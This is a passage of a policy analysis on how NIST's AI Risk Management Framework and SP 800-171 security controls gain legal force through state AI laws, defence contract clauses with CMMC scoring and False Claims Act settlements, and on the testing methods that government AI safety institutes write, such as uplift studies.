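In Colorado the employer would have needed the defence far more often, since the attorney general did not have to prove intent, and it would have been harder to establish. The employer's AI RMF programme would have counted towards the duty, for which the Act listed the AI RMF "or" ISO/IEC 42001, but the defence listed the AI RMF "and" ISO/IEC 42001. An employer that had never adopted ISO/IEC 42001 would have had to argue that the AI RMF alone also qualified as "another" framework at least as strict as the Act. That would have been hard to argue, because the same sentence had already named the AI RMF and paired it with ISO/IEC 42001, and because the AI RMF sets no limit on bias. The employer would also have had to show compliance with the AI RMF's 72 open-ended items, and its best evidence would have been its own paperwork, with no outside certificate.

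The legislators may not have intended the difference between "or" and "and", but it would have determined whether a company that had done everything NIST recommends had a complete defence or only part of one.

### Disclosure in California and New York, a narrow duty in Montana

The main duties in California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) apply to large developers of the most powerful models, who must publish a safety framework describing how they incorporate "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". That phrase does not name NIST, but NIST's AI RMF is an obvious candidate. New York's RAISE Act similarly requires developers to disclose how they "handle" outside standards, according to Fryc's summary. The New York act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to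 The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

Neither state penalises a developer for falling short of NIST's text. California penalises developers for failing to publish a framework, making false statements or breaking their own published framework. Developers there have to follow NIST's wording only as far as they have chosen to adopt it, so a cautious lawyer might well advise a client to commit to less in its framework.

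Montana took the opposite approach in SB 212, a law that mainly protects people's right to use computing power. Deployers of AI systems that control critical infrastructure, such as power stations, must develop a reasonable risk management policy that "considers" the latest version of the AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 or another recognised framework. This duty resembles Colorado's, but it covers far fewer companies and offers no defence in return. A deployer that read NIST's text, wrote down why it disagreed and adopted a different but sensible policy would arguably have complied.

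### Why Colorado repealed its Act

Colorado is the strongest evidence that such references do not steadily turn voluntary frameworks into law. National Law Review reported that Governor Jared Polis signed the 2024 Act with reservations and urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before it took effect. Industry opposed it, and attempts to amend it failed in the 2025 session and again in a special session that August, which only delayed the effective date from 1 February to 30 June 2026. Polis then brought companies, consumer advocates, hospitals and school districts together in a working group to negotiate a replacement.

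An executive order of December 2025 criticised state laws on algorithmic discrimination and led to a Justice Department task force. Its main job is to challenge state AI laws, according to Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to stop the Colorado Act, and the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side in April 2026. On 27 April a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). Arnold & Porter explain that the court did not rule on the merits, because the state was expected to replace the Act.

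Senators introduced the Colorado AI Act's replacement, SB 26-189, on 1 May and Polis signed it on 14 May, according to FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's challenge delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

The new law removes the risk management programme, the impact assessment and the special duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination, and leaves discrimination to the state's existing laws. In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, the privacy campaign group EPIC counted these among "many important safety and testing requirements" that the legislature had given up. According to Fryc, the working group's proposal had already dropped the references to outside standards.

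Nobody seems to have objected to NIST's text. The reference to it was removed along with the duty to manage risk, because a defence based on good risk management makes sense only where the law requires risk management. The new law mostly requires notices. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), a company must tell people when it uses automated technology in an important decision about them. If the decision goes against them, the company has 30 days to describe the technology's role. They can then correct wrong data and ask for a human to reconsider, as far as that is "commercially reasonable". The attorney general does not need NIST's help to check whether a company sent a notice.

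The new law still has some technical provisions, which the legislators wrote themselves. A human review counts as meaningful only if the reviewer has the authority and training to overturn the decision, considers the relevant evidence and does not simply default to the system's output. The attorney general must write further rules by 1 January 2027. Colorado has therefore moved the drafting from a federal institute to its own legislature and attorney general, which are easier to hold to account but have less technical help.

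A company that built an AI RMF programme for Colorado no longer gets special protection there. It has 60 days to cure a violation after the attorney general gives notice, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. Arnold & Porter reported that in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, proposed a policy statement suggesting that federal law may override even this lighter law.

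Other legislators still favour frameworks. Utah added a safe harbour in 2025 for companies that follow recognised ones. Fryc lists bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont that would protect companies from product liability claims if they follow outside standards, and one in Washington that would presume compliance from companies that follow the AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001. Connecticut instead lets its courts treat a company's own anti-bias testing as a mitigating factor. This rewards companies for looking for bias, which is arguably closer to what a legislature wants than documents arranged under NIST's headings.

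### Whether courts already use the framework

Fryc makes the stronger claim that judges now draw on the AI RMF and similar texts when they set the standard of care, even where no statute mentions them. The standard of care is the level of caution that negligence law expects of a reasonable company. If the claim were true, Colorado's repeal would matter much less, because the framework would bind companies everywhere through ordinary lawsuits.

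Fryc cites no ruling in which a court measured a company against the AI RMF, and later uses weaker wording about what courts "can" do. *Elledge v. Richland/Lexington School District Five* (2000) was about a child hurt on a school playground, and *Cook v. Royal Caribbean Cruises* (2012) was a claim against a cruise line. Both support the general rule that a court may consider industry standards and advisory guidelines as evidence of what a careful defendant would have done. Fryc includes the one recent AI case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), because the plaintiff treated a chatbot as a defective product.

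The claim is quite reasonable as a prediction. A plaintiff's expert witness can already cite the AI RMF and ask why the company skipped the testing it describes, and a judge who admits a playground guideline as evidence has little reason to exclude the framework. The laws in Texas and Montana make this easier because they are evidence that legislators consider the framework respectable.

The effect is likely to be modest, though. Playground guidelines specify how soft the ground under a climbing frame should be, and a jury can compare that with the ground the child landed on. The AI RMF recommends that a company measure and document, so a plaintiff can use it to show that the company was careless in general, but not what it should have done about the fault that caused the injury.

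Following the usual practice does not settle a case either. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for cargo lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios, even though few tugs carried them. Some states, including Pennsylvania, exclude evidence of industry standards from certain product liability cases.

The framework could even hurt a company that follows it. Courts are usually reluctant to award punitive damages, which are extra sums meant to punish, against a defendant that met industry standards. Fryc notes an exception in *Flax v. DaimlerChrysler* (2008), where the company met the standards but knew of a remaining risk and did nothing. A company that carefully follows the framework's "measure" function will have a record of many known risks. If it then accepts one of them, as the "manage" function allows, a plaintiff's lawyer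 can use that record as evidence that the company knew of the risk.

### What federal prosecutors look for

Federal prosecutors also judge how well companies manage AI when deciding whether to bring charges or settle. On 3 December 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance on how they should assess compliance programmes at companies that develop or use AI. Attorney General Todd Blanche's nine-page memo adds to the department's existing manual and to its guidance on compliance programmes. That guidance had included questions about AI since September 2024, when Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Gives Prosecutors AI Risk Assessment Rules for Company Talks* (2024) reported that prosecutors would ask whether a company had assessed the risks of its technology.

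The memo creates no new legal duties and requires no particular test, method of record-keeping or compliance structure. Prosecutors are to look at what the company allowed its AI to do, who was responsible for overseeing it, and whether the controls were a reasonable response to the risks. They may credit a sensible programme even if it failed to prevent the misconduct. Robinson (2026), in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*, highlighted the part on records, which must "permit a reliable account" of what people instructed and what the system then did. For example, prosecutors should ask whether it was reasonable for a company to choose a service that keeps no copy of prompts and answers.

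The department's announcement, Robinson's account and Smalley's *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (2026) do not mention NIST. The outside document both reporters name is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary text from September 2026 that Blanche's memo treats as informative. Any reference to NIST in the memo is therefore probably minor.

An AI RMF programme would still help a company under investigation, because the company could use many of the programme's records to answer prosecutors' questions. But prosecutors have discretion over how much credit, if any, to give the programme. In Texas, a company that proves the defence cannot be found liable, whereas a federal prosecutor who finds the same programme well designed may still bring charges if employees took part in a crime.

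### When NIST edits the framework

When a law makes an outside document part of itself by naming it, lawyers call this incorporation by reference. The law can refer to a fixed version, which stays the same until the legislature votes to change it, or to whatever version is current. Colorado chose the "latest version" of the framework for both its duty and its defence, Montana did the same for its duty, and Texas refers to the "most recent version" of the Generative AI Profile. Colorado went further with red teaming, which it defined as whatever NIST defines or uses the term to mean, without naming a document.

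Colorado's drafters had a practical reason not to refer only to the 2023 text of NIST's framework. The state passed its Act in May 2024, and a reference to that text alone would have been out of date by July, when NIST published the Generative AI Profile.

The drawback is that NIST can change state law without anyone in the state voting on it. When NIST publishes a new version, a Texas company relying on the internal review defence has to follow the new text, with no grace period. NIST has said it will formally review the framework, with public input, by 2028, but a Texan who objects to a change can only submit a comment like anyone else.

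NIST's framework constrains companies less when a state law makes it part of a duty than when the law makes it part of a defence. A power company in Montana, for example, has to consider the latest version but can disagree with it. A company that relies on a defence has to show that it complied.

A change to the framework could also work against the purpose of a state's law. The White House has already told NIST to revise the framework. If NIST removed the material on harmful bias from the Generative AI Profile, a company in Texas could drop its bias tests and still substantially comply with the most recent version, even though the Texas Act prohibits unlawful discrimination.

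Some state courts have refused to let a legislature adopt in advance whatever an outside body later writes. Others have upheld such laws by reading them to mean the version that existed when the law passed. If a Texas court took the second approach, companies would be left with the July 2024 profile, however old it had become.

Legislators can limit the problem in a few ways. Colorado, Texas and Montana accept other recognised frameworks, so a company that dislikes NIST's new version can use another, although no one has settled which frameworks count as recognised. New York's S 1169, a bill on automated decisions, would let the state's attorney general designate alternatives to the AI RMF. That would give the choice to an elected official, who would need enough technical staff to make it well. The most democratic option would be to cite a fixed version in the law and set a date for review,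 which would require legislators to return to the subject every few years. Federal buyers face the same choice between a fixed and a current text when they write NIST's security requirements into defence contracts.

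## Defence contracts that require NIST's security controls

The Defense Department requires suppliers that hold sensitive government information to follow the security measures in NIST Special Publication 800-171. Suppliers accused of misreporting how well they followed them have paid the government millions of dollars. The publication covers cybersecurity, not AI, but no other text by a research institute has led so clearly to penalties.

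### From guideline to contract clause

NIST published SP 800-171 in 2015 to protect "controlled unclassified information", which is information that is not secret but that the law or government policy still protects, such as technical drawings of aircraft parts. NIST selected the controls a private company would need from its much longer catalogue for federal agencies' own systems. Revision 2, from 2020, has 110 requirements, which range from scanning for viruses to escorting visitors, but the document does not bind any company on its own.

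The Defense Department made NIST's SP 800-171 binding on suppliers through DFARS 252.204-7012, a clause in the department's supplement to the federal purchasing rules. Suppliers that handled protected information had to implement the document's 110 requirements by the end of 2017 and pass the clause on to subcontractors who also handled the information. Congress did not vote on the requirements. For several years, the department mostly relied on suppliers' own statements that they had complied.

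The department then required suppliers to score themselves against SP 800-171 and enter the result in a government database. This interim rule took effect on 30 November 2020, according to the Federal Register (2024). Congress had meanwhile ordered the department, in the defence policy act for 2020, to create a consistent framework for its suppliers' cybersecurity. The department responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which requires a company to prove a given level of security before it can win a contract. The department published the programme's rule in the Federal Register (2024) in October 2024 and began writing CMMC into contracts on 10 November 2025.

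CMMC has three levels. Level 1 covers 15 basic requirements from the general federal purchasing rules, Level 2 covers all 110 in SP 800-171, and Level 3 adds 24 from a NIST supplement. The Level 2 requirements are identical to NIST's, with only a prefix added to each number, according to McDermott's *CMMC Level 2*.

### How a supplier scores 85

A supplier that meets every requirement scores 110 and loses five, three or one points for each requirement it fails. The Defense Department chose these weights, drawing partly on NIST's distinction between basic and derived requirements. The counts below are based on the lists in eCFR's *CMMC Scoring Methodology*, the online text of the federal rule.

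| Points lost | Requirements | Effect of a failure, in the department's view | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42 | Could lead to serious exploitation of the network or theft of data | Protecting systems from malicious code |
| 3 or 5 | 2 | Depends on how much the supplier has done | Multi-factor authentication; encryption |
| 3 | 14 | Specific and confined | Giving users only the access they need |
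| 1 | 51 | Limited or indirect | Limiting failed log-in attempts |
| No value | 1 | No assessment is possible without it | A system security plan |

A supplier that failed every requirement would lose 44 × 5 + 14 × 3 + 51 × 1 = 313 points from a starting score of 110, leaving it with −203. The Department of Defense's *CMMC Alignment NIST Standards* gives that figure as the lowest possible score.

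A supplier with some gaps can get a conditional certificate, provided it scores at least 88 out of 110, or 80%. For example, a machine shop that fails four five-point requirements, one three-point requirement and two one-point requirements loses 25 points and scores 85, so it does not qualify.

Closing the three-point gap would raise the shop's score to exactly 88, but it would still not qualify. Under eCFR's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), a supplier can leave open only requirements worth one point, except for encryption that it uses but that lacks federal validation, which is worth three. The shop has to fix all four five-point failures, and the three-point one too unless it falls under the encryption exception. Fixing all five would raise its score to 108, and the shop would then have 180 days to close the two remaining one-point gaps.

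Six requirements cannot be left open: the system security plan, controls on external connections, controls on publicly posted information, visitor escorts, physical access logs, and management of physical access. The minimum score of 88 therefore matters less than it seems, since a supplier whose gaps are all worth one point falls below it only with 23 or more.

The assessor, whether an employee or an outsider, can rarely give partial credit. A requirement counts as met only if the evidence satisfies every applicable objective in SP 800-171A, NIST's companion text on assessment, and draft policies do not count as evidence. Assessors can show some leniency for temporary faults that the supplier is already tracking and correcting. A senior official must affirm that the supplier complies after each assessment and every year after that.

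### The department suspends outside checks

Private assessors were due to check most Level 2 suppliers from 10 November 2026, but the Department of War suspended that phase on 13 July. In the department's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (2026), chief information officer Kirsten Davies blamed compliance costs that small businesses could not bear and said there were too few assessors to do the work in time. According to the law blog Byte Back (2026), the department also instructed contracting officers in a companion memo to remove requirements for outside certification from solicitations and existing contracts.

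Companies must still score themselves, and the government still carries out some assessments. Clause 7012 remains in force, so companies must still follow NIST's text. DefenseScoop reported that the Department of War received over 1,100 responses when it asked industry about reform. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that the department's task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps by late October. But the department's *About CMMC* still describes the programme as paused in its first phase.

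Self-assessment is a weak check. Poireault (2026) reported in *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* that suppliers' scores had reached an all-time high while the suppliers doubted their accuracy. With outside certification on hold, fraud law is the main deterrent against inflated scores.

### Fraud cases over missing controls

Under the False Claims Act, anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for federal money is liable for up to three times the government's loss, plus penalties. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. Private citizens can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the proceeds, which gives employees a reason to report their employers. In 2021 the Justice Department began a programme to use the Act against contractors with poor cybersecurity.

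These are eight of the settlements that followed, with what the government alleged in each.

| Company or university | Settlement | Amount | Alleged failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penn State | October 2024 | $1.25 million | Missing controls on 15 defence and NASA contracts, and inadequate plans to fix known gaps |
| MORSECORP | March 2025 | $4.6 million | Years of missing controls and an inaccurate score |
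| Raytheon and Nightwing | May 2025 | $8.4 million | No system security plan for an internal network used on 29 contracts |
| Aero Turbine and Gallant Capital | July 2025 | $1.75 million | Some controls missing from January 2018 to February 2020 |
| Georgia Tech's research corporation | September 2025 | $875,000 | No antivirus tools at a cybersecurity laboratory, and a false score of 98 |
| Swiss Automation | December 2025 | About $420,000 | Inadequate protection for drawings of parts |
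| LOGZONE | June 2026 | $507,144 | A self-assessed score of 110 that auditors put at −170 |
| Honeywell Aerospace | September 2026 | $2,042,518 | One business unit's failure to meet the security terms of a defence contract |

The LOGZONE case shows how much the score strengthens the government's case against a contractor. LOGZONE, a logistics company in Alabama, had two Navy contracts, according to Arnold & Porter's *Not So Perfect* (2026). National Law Review's *LOGZONE Inc.'s $507,144 FCA Settlement* (2026) reports that the company gave itself a perfect score, and that in 2024 the department's own assessors found it near the bottom of the scale. On the weights above, it had lost 280 of a possible 313 points. The government needed no whistleblower because the audit led straight to the Justice Department, according to Foley's *DOJ's LOGZONE Settlement Highlights FCA Risk in Cybersecurity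 Compliance Representations*. Before 2020, a company in LOGZONE's position would have broken a promise to implement a long document, and lawyers could have argued for months about how far it fell short. By 2024, it had also entered an incorrect score in a government database.

The score was also at issue in the MORSECORP and Georgia Tech cases. Georgia Tech had reported a score of 98 for its whole campus, but the government said it had no campus-wide system. Raytheon lacked a security plan, the one requirement that carries no points.

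A settlement ends a dispute with a payment, normally without any finding that the company broke the law. Mondaq's *DOJ Settles Cybersecurity FCA Claims With PE Firm And Government Contractors* notes this about Aero Turbine and its part-owner, the private equity firm Gallant Capital. No judge decides whether the missing control mattered to the government's decision to pay, which a plaintiff must prove under the False Claims Act, and the result does not bind other courts. A court might have answered some of these questions after the government sued Georgia Tech in 2024 and the university disputed the claims, but the two sides settled before trial. The MORSECORP settlement is more informative because the company admitted the underlying facts, as the contracts lawyer Jack Walbran explained in Defense and Munitions' *$4.6M warning shot* (2026).

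It is also hard to tell from a settlement which parts of NIST's text matter. Swiss Automation settled for about $420,000, according to Arnold & Porter's *NIST SP Standards Strike Again* (2025), after a suit by a former quality-control manager, who received $65,000. The agreement covers nine purchase orders but names no particular missing control, according to Mondaq's reprint of the article. A payment also doesn't mean that anyone stole anything, since a company can be liable for a false certification even if no attack occurred, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *DOJ Doubles Down on Contractor Cyber Compliance Scrutiny*.

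The settlements show that ignoring NIST's text can cost a contractor money, and that the government will pursue firms of very different sizes. Shumaker's *DOJ's $2 Million Honeywell Settlement Reinforces Cybersecurity as a False Claims* treats cybersecurity as a matter of corporate governance and accurate contracting as well as information security. The suspension of outside certification may help some future defendants, who could argue that a department willing to drop the checks did not care much about the score. That argument would be hard to win while clause 7012 stands and the department still requires the self-assessments.

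### Why the department froze the old revision

Clause 7012 originally required whichever version of SP 800-171 was in effect when the Defense Department invited bids. In the spring of 2024 NIST was about to publish Revision 3, which every new contract would have required immediately. Some state AI laws similarly refer to the latest version of a NIST text.

On 2 May 2024 the department issued a "class deviation", an order that changes a standard clause across a whole category of contracts. Contracting officers had to use a replacement clause that requires Revision 2, and the order had no end date. NIST published Revision 3 twelve days later, but defence suppliers' obligations did not change. *Not So Fast, NIST* (2024), an alert from the law firm Wiley, described the order as the department retaking control over which requirements apply to its contracts.

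The department kept Revision 2 for mostly practical reasons. It needed time to align its own supporting mechanisms, according to Clark Hill's *DOD Issues Class Deviation Regarding Cyber Security Requirements*. Summit 7's *Crisis Averted* explains that the draft CMMC rule also named Revision 2, so suppliers would have needed one version for their contracts and another for their certificates. (Summit 7 sells compliance services to these suppliers.) The department's scoring would also have stopped working, because it assigned points to the 110 requirements in Revision 2, and Revision 3 has 97.

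The final CMMC rule specifies Revision 2 with its updates to January 2021, so the department would have to amend the rule to move to Revision 3. NIST therefore controls the wording of each version, while the department decides which version applies, how much each requirement is worth and who checks compliance. Revision 3 would also give the department more say over the wording, because NIST left blanks in some requirements, such as how often a company must do something. The department published the values it wants for those blanks in April 2025.

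Freezing the required version protects suppliers from sudden changes, but it also keeps them on 2020 security advice that NIST has since replaced. The Defense Department, which wrote neither version, decides when the freeze is no longer worthwhile.

### Could the same thing happen with AI guidance?

NIST's security requirements gained force because suppliers could not easily refuse the buyer, assessors could count the requirements, and a fraud statute punished false answers. The fraud statute already backs AI guidance too, because the False Claims Act covers false claims for federal money whatever the product. A vendor that charged an agency for safety tests it had never run would risk liability.

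The government's power as a buyer is more doubtful when it deals with leading AI developers. A machine shop that depends on Navy orders has to accept the Navy's terms, but these developers have many other customers and could turn down a contract over a clause they disliked. The government would probably have more power over smaller firms that build AI tools mainly for federal use.

AI guidance lacks countable requirements most of all. An agency could weight each of the AI RMF's subcategories, as the Defense Department did with NIST's security requirements, but compliance would be harder to check. An assessor can check a laptop for antivirus software, but the AI RMF sets no limit on bias, so an assessor could mostly check only that a report on bias exists. A vague promise is also hard to prove false, so a supplier that says only that its work "aligns with" the framework gives prosecutors little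 to use.

SP 800-171 already applies to AI tools in one respect. Under the CMMC rule, a cloud provider that handles protected information for a supplier must meet federal cloud security requirements. An engineer who pastes a controlled drawing into an ordinary commercial chatbot could therefore put her employer in breach. This requirement covers where the drawing goes, but not whether the chatbot's answer is safe or accurate.

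In the defence policy act for fiscal 2026, Congress told the Defense Department to develop a security framework for the AI it acquires, covering risks such as tampering and theft. The framework is to draw on existing texts, including NIST's 800 series, and extend programmes such as CMMC. The department is to write the framework into its purchasing rules while it reconsiders CMMC itself.

Other federal contract terms for AI are not based on NIST's work. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to require truthfulness and ideological neutrality, two principles from an executive order, in contracts for large language models. A supplier can show that it has locked a server room, but it would struggle to show that a model is neutral, and the government would find it just as hard to prove in a fraud case that it is not. Contract clauses are therefore likely to work sooner for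 the security of AI systems than for their behaviour, unless someone devises tests of behaviour as clear-cut as checking whether antivirus software is installed.

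## Testing methods written by government AI safety institutes

The AI safety institutes spend much of their effort on how to test what an AI model does, a problem that contract clauses cannot solve. Britain and the United States announced the first two institutes in November 2023, and other governments soon set up their own. IAPS's *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, a think tank brief on the British, American and Japanese bodies, groups their work under research, standards and cooperation with other governments and industry. None of the three had regulatory powers. In the EU, by contrast, the standards feed into a wider regulatory process.

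### Four institutes compared

Testing a model and writing a testing method are separate jobs, even if the same staff do both. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro covered one model and mattered less once a newer one came out. A method stays useful for longer, and a regulator or auditor who has never met its authors can use it.

CAISSI has published several methods. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft open for comment until 31 March 2026, is about benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that a computer can mark. Its stated aim is "voluntary adoption". Other papers cover the statistics of test results and the monitoring of models after release. NIST has also begun work on how organisations should respond when an AI system misbehaves or is attacked. More than 400 people attended its workshop on the subject in May 2026, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident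 Management* (2026) lists updating its incident response guidelines among the next steps.

| Institute | Host | Main work | Legal tie to a regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | A central government department | Tests advanced models before and after release; studies safeguards | None |
| CAISSI | NIST, in the Department of Commerce | Evaluates models under voluntary agreements; drafts guidelines | None |
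| Japan's AI Safety Institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the economy ministry | Writes guides to evaluating and red teaming AI systems | None |
| South Korea's AI Safety Institute | ETRI, a state-funded electronics laboratory | Studies evaluation criteria; supports companies that have safety duties | The AI Basic Act lists its tasks, and the science ministry enforces the Act |

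UK AISI is large for an AI safety institute, with over 100 technical staff and a further £120 million since October. The others started small. Congress allowed up to $10 million to set up the American institute in 2024, and South Korea's opened that November with plans for about 30 staff.

### How an uplift study works

On 24 November 2026 CAISSI published *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, an initial public draft open for comment until 22 February 2027. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) presents the draft as Special Publication 2400-801.

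Measuring uplift, a person's gain from using the model, matters because benchmarks do not capture it. A model may answer virology questions better than most virologists and still be little help to a beginner who cannot keep a cell culture alive. To measure uplift, an evaluator has to recruit people and watch them work.

Suppose an evaluator recruits 80 biology students to attempt a harmless laboratory task that requires some of the skills needed to make a pathogen. The evaluator randomly assigns 40 students to use the internet and the other 40 to use both the internet and the AI model. If 8 students succeed without the model (20%) and 14 succeed with it (35%), the measured uplift is 15 percentage points.

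That is less informative than it looks, because the groups are small. The standard error, a measure of how far chance alone would move the result from one run of the study to the next, is

√(0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 40 + 0.35 × 0.65 ÷ 40) ≈ 0.098,

or about 10 points. The usual 95% range extends roughly two standard errors either way, from −4 to +34 points. So the same result fits a model that is useless to the students and a model that more than doubles their success rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true uplift of 15 points, the evaluator would need about 135 people in each group. A study that size takes time to recruit and run, and the developer may have released a successor before the results are in.

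*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), an independent set of guidelines, uses a standard scheme from social science that divides the weaknesses of an experiment into four kinds. Statistical validity includes whether the sample is large enough. Internal validity concerns whether the model caused the difference between the groups, which would be unclear if students in the comparison group used a chatbot on their phones. Construct validity concerns whether the harmless task is a fair substitute for the dangerous one, which researchers cannot ethically set. External validity concerns how much a week with students shows about a determined group with money and a year to work.

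Kelly and colleagues add a fifth heading for transparency, repeatability and verification. This heading is awkward for weapons research, because a detailed protocol for testing weapons-related skills could help people who want to build weapons.

The comparison group in an uplift study probably matters most to a future lawmaker. Joint testing guidance from NAAIMES (2026), the international network of these institutes, describes uplift studies as measuring a user's ability against a "status quo", such as the internet. But the internet keeps changing, as search engines now answer questions with AI and anyone can download last year's open-weight models.

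If a government forbids the release of any model that raises beginners' success rate by more than 15 percentage points over the status quo, three successive models that each add 10 points could all pass, even though together they raise the rate from 20% to 50%. A fixed baseline avoids this. In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI measured the help a model gives to novices against the tools available in 2021. But a fixed baseline may force a developer to hold back a model that adds nothing to what its competitors already sell. Statisticians can explain the difference between the two baselines, but choosing one means deciding whether the law should limit the danger added by each new product or the total danger.

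### Who could require the method

For SP 2400-801 to become a requirement, someone other than NIST would have to adopt it.

According to NIST, CAISI has agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, evaluate AI at the procurement stage for USAi, a government AI platform. An agency could require contractors to follow SP 2400-801 by naming it in a contract, as the Defense Department did with SP 800-171, but it would have little reason to. An agency buying an office assistant, for example, cares much more about whether the assistant leaks documents than whether it could teach someone to culture bacteria.

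Institutes' testing methods are more likely to become binding through laws that require testing without saying how to do it. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, which it defines to include "expert-level assistance" in creating a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon. An uplift study is the obvious way to test whether a model gives such help, but the Act leaves the method to the developer. A developer that committed to SP 2400-801 in its published framework would have to follow it.

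The EU's AI Act goes a little further. Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". In 2024, when the Act became law, hardly any such protocols existed, so the phrase amounts to an invitation to whoever writes them. (The EU's own code of practice supplies some of the missing detail.)

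At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable. They also agreed to consider the results of outside evaluations, including those by their home governments, "as appropriate", which leaves each company free to decide that a result is irrelevant.

The newest American arrangement is also voluntary. In August 2026 the leading developers agreed at the White House to a framework that lets the government review the most capable ("frontier") models, which Trump had ordered officials to create in June. The administration did not plan to publish the text, including which models it covers and at what thresholds, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Smaller laboratories objected, with reason, since a company cannot prepare for a test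 whose threshold it does not know. The main companies have agreed to this unpublished framework, while CAISSI's uplift draft, which anyone can read and criticise, has so far bound no one.

### South Korea's Act and Britain's missing bill

South Korea has the clearest legal path from a testing institute to a duty on companies. Its AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, sets safety duties for companies whose systems took more than a set amount of computing power to train. These companies must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the Minister of Science and ICT.

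The Act requires the minister to specify how companies should do this. It also lets the ministry run an AI safety institute, whose tasks include researching evaluation criteria and methods and helping companies carry out their safety duties. So the institute can supply the technical content, but the ministry issues the text that companies have to work from. The ministry can order a company to correct a breach and fine it up to 30 million won (about $20,000) if it disobeys.

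The ministry promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines, so for now companies are complying in anticipation of enforcement. South Korea has the tightest legal chain of the four countries, but even after the grace period, the fine will be trivial for a company that can afford to train such a system. A public order from the ministry would probably worry the company more. One advantage over Colorado's and Texas's references to NIST is that a minister who answers to the National Assembly must sign the technical rules before they apply.

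Britain has the stronger institute but no such law. In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. The government was more cautious when it set out its programme in the King's Speech that July, saying it would seek to establish "appropriate legislation". In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said a bill would make the companies' voluntary agreements on testing legally binding and turn the institute into an arm's length body, with some independence from ministers.

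Britain still has no such Act, and UK AISI still depends on companies to give it access voluntarily. Under a bill like the one Kyle described, its staff could run the same tests as now, but a company that refused access would be breaking the law. The institute would also have to defend its choice of tests to companies with good lawyers, and it would probably lose some of the speed that makes these bodies useful. Compulsory access is worth that loss, but the loss may help explain why people who like the present arrangement are in no hurry to change it.

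### Fort's case for international standards

A standard agreed by many countries can affect more countries than any of these national measures. World Trade Organization rules direct members to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards where they exist, so a testing method adopted as an international standard could enter the law of countries that did not help draft it.

Kristina Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards for Frontier AI Safety*, argued that the institutes are well placed to help write such standards. They have technical experts on staff, a mandate to work with other countries, and the standing to bring together companies and academics at home. They are also part of government, unlike most members of standards committees. An institute can therefore bring test results to a committee where the other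 experts often work for the companies whose products the standard will cover.

Fort compared three groups of countries that could do the work. The first is the signatories of the Seoul Declaration, a 2024 statement on AI safety by ten countries and the EU. The second is the United States, its partners and China. The third is open to all countries. A small group of like-minded governments can agree quickly, but countries outside it have less reason to accept a text they never discussed. A global process has more legitimacy but will probably take years, by which time the models it was meant to cover will be obsolete. Fort proposed running all three tracks at once, with the institutes taking part in each to keep them consistent.

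The narrow track has moved the furthest. The network of institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024, and its 2026 guidance is close to a shared method. That guidance refers readers to NIST's draft on benchmark testing of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and to work by METR, an independent evaluation group. So a voluntary American draft is already a reference for other governments' institutes, although NIST has not finalized it and no standards body has adopted it.

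That speed supports Fort's argument, but the narrow track gives up a lot of legitimacy to achieve it. The network's guidance came from officials in a few mostly rich countries. If a formal committee later starts from that guidance, as ANSI expects committees to do with NIST's zero drafts, everyone else will be amending choices that a few institutes have already made, including the choice of the internet as an example of the status quo.

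IAPS reported an older criticism that the institutes duplicate existing standards bodies. This criticism has some merit for general matters such as quality management, where ISO has decades of experience. It has much less for testing uplift, because few members of an ordinary standards committee have ever run a trial of whether a chatbot helps a novice in a laboratory.

### The White House Accord and the bill blocked the same day

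The United States has meanwhile taken up a rival approach that hardly needs the institutes. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an accord at the White House with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia, and with Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

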